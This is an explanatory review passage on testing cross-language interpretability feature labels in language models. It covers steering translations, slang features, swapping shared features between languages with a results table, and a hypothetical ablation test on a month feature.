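The translation experiment comes closer to a test of hand labels. For each concept, Brinkmann and colleagues looked through the shared features and chose the one whose activations were easiest to interpret. They then raised that feature's activation while Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish, aiming to change only the tense, number or gender of the translation. They left gender out for Turkish, which does not mark it.

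They set the feature to a multiple of its highest activation on 20 million tokens of multilingual text. At each step of the translation, they changed the feature only at the last token, because changing it at more tokens tended to produce degenerate text. They then ran the steered and unsteered translations through the unmodified model and used the classifiers to check whether the concept had changed.

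The paper plots the success rates without printing the figures. It reports that changing one feature was often enough to change the translation, but that for some concepts it often wasn't. Each setting had 64 examples, so a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, and small differences between languages could be due to chance. The outputs of the classifiers for other concepts rarely changed, which suggests that the edits were specific. But an edit with no effect would also leave those outputs unchanged, so this is evidence of specificity only where the edit succeeded.

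The researchers had to tune the strength of the intervention separately for each concept and language, which they call "significant manual tuning" on the project page. Some edits still failed or produced nonsense, such as the same token repeated over and over. The researchers don't describe using separate examples to choose the strength, so the success rates may be somewhat too high. The tuning also weakens the claim that a feature does the same thing in every language. If a "past tense" feature needs twice as much activation in Turkish as in French, the label may be correct for both languages, but a user can't reuse the French setting in Turkish.

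### Informal language in nine languages

The slang features in *A Universal Vibe?* come from English, Hebrew and Russian text. Every target word, such as "fire" or "sick", has both a literal and a slang meaning, so a feature can't score well just by recognising the word. The researchers collected examples for 130 words in English but only 18 in Hebrew and 15 in Russian, and five words account for 78.5% of the Hebrew slang examples.

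In Gemma 2 9B, nine features in layer 9 and ten in layer 20 were among the top 100 for slang in all three languages. The researchers shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times to see how large the overlap would be by chance. The average overlap was 0.74 features and the maximum was seven.

They then averaged the directions of the ten layer 20 features, scaled the result to length 1 and added it to the model's activations at strengths from −150 to 100. The model completed 20 sentence openings, such as "In my opinion, the movie was", in nine languages. GPT-4o-mini rated the formality of each completion from 0 to 1.

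Higher strengths made the text less formal in every language. The correlation between strength and formality was −0.51 in English and Russian and −0.40 in Hebrew. Correlations were similar in the six languages that were not used to choose the features, ranging from −0.33 in Georgian to −0.51 in Japanese, with German, Hindi, Thai and Amharic in between. Average formality in these six fell from 0.55 at the most formal setting to 0.25 at the most informal.

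Random features had no such effect. In a separate test with strengths of −150, 0 and 150, the shared features gave a correlation of −0.79 in English and −0.74 in German, while five sets of ten random features averaged 0.01 in English and −0.06 in German. This is strong evidence that changing just any features by a large amount does not produce the effect, although the researchers ran the control in only these two languages.

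GPT-4o-mini's ratings are less certain in some languages than in others. They correlated with human ratings at 0.80 in German and 0.77 in English, but only 0.47 in Hebrew and 0.37 in Russian. Nobody checked them against human ratings in the remaining five languages. About 10% of completions also switched from the target language to another, mostly English.

The label "informal" predicts these results, but "enthusiastic" could also explain them. The published informal completions of the film sentence are all praise: "so good" in English, a Russian word for "awesome" and a Hebrew phrase for "really fun". The tokens that the two strongest features promote include "dope", "awesome" and "coolest", which fit either label. The researchers acknowledge that slang and literal uses can differ in emotion and attitude as well as in register. Openings that invite a complaint would help distinguish the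 two labels, because "informal" predicts casual grumbling and "enthusiastic" predicts praise.

The test also covers ten features at once, so it can't confirm a label for any one of them. Roughly half of the features shared by all three languages promote tokens with no obvious connection to slang, and some may contribute little.

A further experiment shows that a feature's rank in one language is a poor guide to its effect there. The researchers steered English using features that were in the top 20 for both Hebrew and Russian but not for English. The correlation in English was −0.72 at layer 20, stronger than with features in the top 20 for all three languages. An annotator who dropped these features because they were outside the English top 20 would have lost some of the most effective ones.

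### Swapping shared features between languages

Suppose a month feature activates at 6.1 on "March" and 5.4 on the French "mars". If later layers use the feature the same way in both languages, raising its activation on "mars" to 6.1 should hardly change the output. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* applies this idea to whole sets of features, using school mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese.

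Five small models attempted each problem separately in six languages. For each model, the researchers kept only the problems it got right in all six, which left 60 for Llama, the fewest, and 202 for the larger Qwen model, the most. Each autoencoder has up to 128 active features per token. For two solutions to the same problem, the researchers found the features active in both at the same distance from the end of the reasoning. They copied the values of these features from one solution into the other and left all other features unchanged.

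They measured the damage by the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities before and after the swap, which is zero if nothing changes. Since some models share many more features than others, they divide by the number of features swapped:

damage per feature = (average KL between languages − average KL within a language) / average number of shared features

The table gives the lowest and highest values across layers for ordinary autoencoders. The last column shows how often the most likely next token changed.

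| Model | Active features shared | KL per shared feature | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–97% | 0.009–0.026 | 18–63% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 12–62% | 0.008–0.046 | 17–36% |
| Qwen3-4B | 14–51% | 0.005–0.017 | 13–38% |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 0.003–0.011 | 5–13% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% | 0.004–0.018 | 9–18% |

In both Qwen models, the proportion of features that are shared, meaning they fire in both languages, rises with depth. In Gemma, nearly all features are shared, but swapping them still changed the next token in at least 18% of cases. Firing in both languages therefore does not guarantee that a feature's values are interchangeable. Part of the damage in Gemma comes from swapping more features, so damage per feature is the better comparison between models.

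For seven combinations of model and layer, the researchers also copied values from a different problem and shuffled the values among the shared features. With ordinary autoencoders, values from a different problem did more damage than values from the same problem in five of the seven cases, and shuffled values did more damage in all seven. In Gemma's layer 21, the damage per feature was 0.0088 for the same problem, 0.0081 for a different one and 0.0645 for shuffled values. The shared values there clearly matter, but they seem to reflect something common to all the solutions, such as their format, more than the problem being solved.

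The researchers also trained autoencoders with an extra reward for similar feature activations on the same problem in different languages. This made the languages look more alike in almost every layer of every model. The extra reward reduced the damage per feature in all 25 layers tested in the two Qwen models, but in only 7 of 17 in Llama, 7 of 20 in Phi and none of 16 in Gemma. So features can match more closely across languages without becoming better substitutes for one another.

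Some of the damage may come from matching tokens by their distance from the end of each solution. The token 100 places from the end may be a number in German and a verb in English, so even an ideal number feature would have different values there. The scale of the activations also affects the results. When the researchers repeated the swap with rescaled activations, the results for Qwen did not change materially, but which autoencoder was better changed in three of the four layers they rechecked in Llama and Phi.

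The swap changes all shared features together, so this study's hand labels, such as "answer-boundary marker", have not been tested by intervention. To test this label, the researchers could ablate one feature with that label at the full stop that ends the reasoning. If the label is right, the model should become less likely to start its answer there, in both Chinese and English.

### How much a success or failure proves

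If ablating a feature changes the output as predicted, and ablating matched control features does not, that is good evidence that the model uses the feature on those sentences. It is weaker evidence for the label's wording. Raising a feature for "plural", "several people" or "the word 'they'" could turn "was" into "were" in the same English sentences. Sentences about several machines would help to distinguish these labels.

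*ChronoLens* has a useful rule for testing whether an effect holds across its five languages. It inserts a shared feature and checks whether a classifier's score moves in the same direction in most of the other languages. The rule uses only categories with the same interpretation in all five, which excludes tense and subordinate clauses. It is rather lenient, because if the directions were random, at least three of the four other languages would still match about 31% of the time. The size of the effect therefore matters too. *ChronoLens* leaves features with weak or ambiguous effects unassigned, and a careful annotator should do the same.

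Ablating a feature may have little effect only because other features encode the same information. Suppose two features both mark a subject as plural, and the model gives "were" a probability of 0.90. Removing either feature might leave the probability at 0.88, while removing both reduces it to 0.30. Feature splitting makes such duplicates likely, and *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) suggests adding them to the set used for steering. It also finds that the features with the highest activation-based scores are often not the best ones to steer with. The reconstruction error can also hide a feature's importance, because the standard ablation procedure leaves the error unchanged and it may still carry information about grammatical number.

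A steering test can also be unsuitable for a feature's layer. In the study by Arad and colleagues, about 60% of the features had output scores below 0.01, so most randomly chosen features would do badly in a steering test even if their labels accurately described the text that activates them. If a "plural" feature in an early layer fails to produce plural verbs, the annotator should try ablating it and look for an effect on features in later layers before rejecting the label.

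### Places, units and dates

Published tests that change a place, unit or date feature and compare the effect across languages are hard to find. Templeton and colleagues steered with the Golden Gate Bridge feature but did not report doing so in each language in which it fires. Harrasse and colleagues traced how models complete lists of seasons, and they intervened on language features in the final layers to suppress one language and substitute another. Such an edit should turn "winter" into "hiver", but it can't confirm that any feature represents winter.

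In a hypothetical test of a month feature, the annotator ablates the feature on the month name in each opening and measures the probability the model assigns to the correct next month.

| Opening | "March" | "Month names" | "Starts with the letters mar" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The month after March is | "April" falls | "April" falls | "April" falls |
| Le mois qui suit mars est (French) | "avril" falls | "avril" falls | "avril" falls |
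| 3월 다음 달은 (Korean) | "4월" falls | "4월" falls | no change |
| The month after June is | no change | "July" falls | no change |

The prompt about June separates "March" from "month names", and the Korean one rules out the possibility that the feature only tracks spelling. "The day after Tuesday is" would be a useful addition, because a fall in the probability of "Wednesday" would suggest that the feature covers dates or ordered lists in general. If ablating the feature changes nothing in any language, the annotator should ablate it together with its closest neighbours before concluding that the model doesn't use it.
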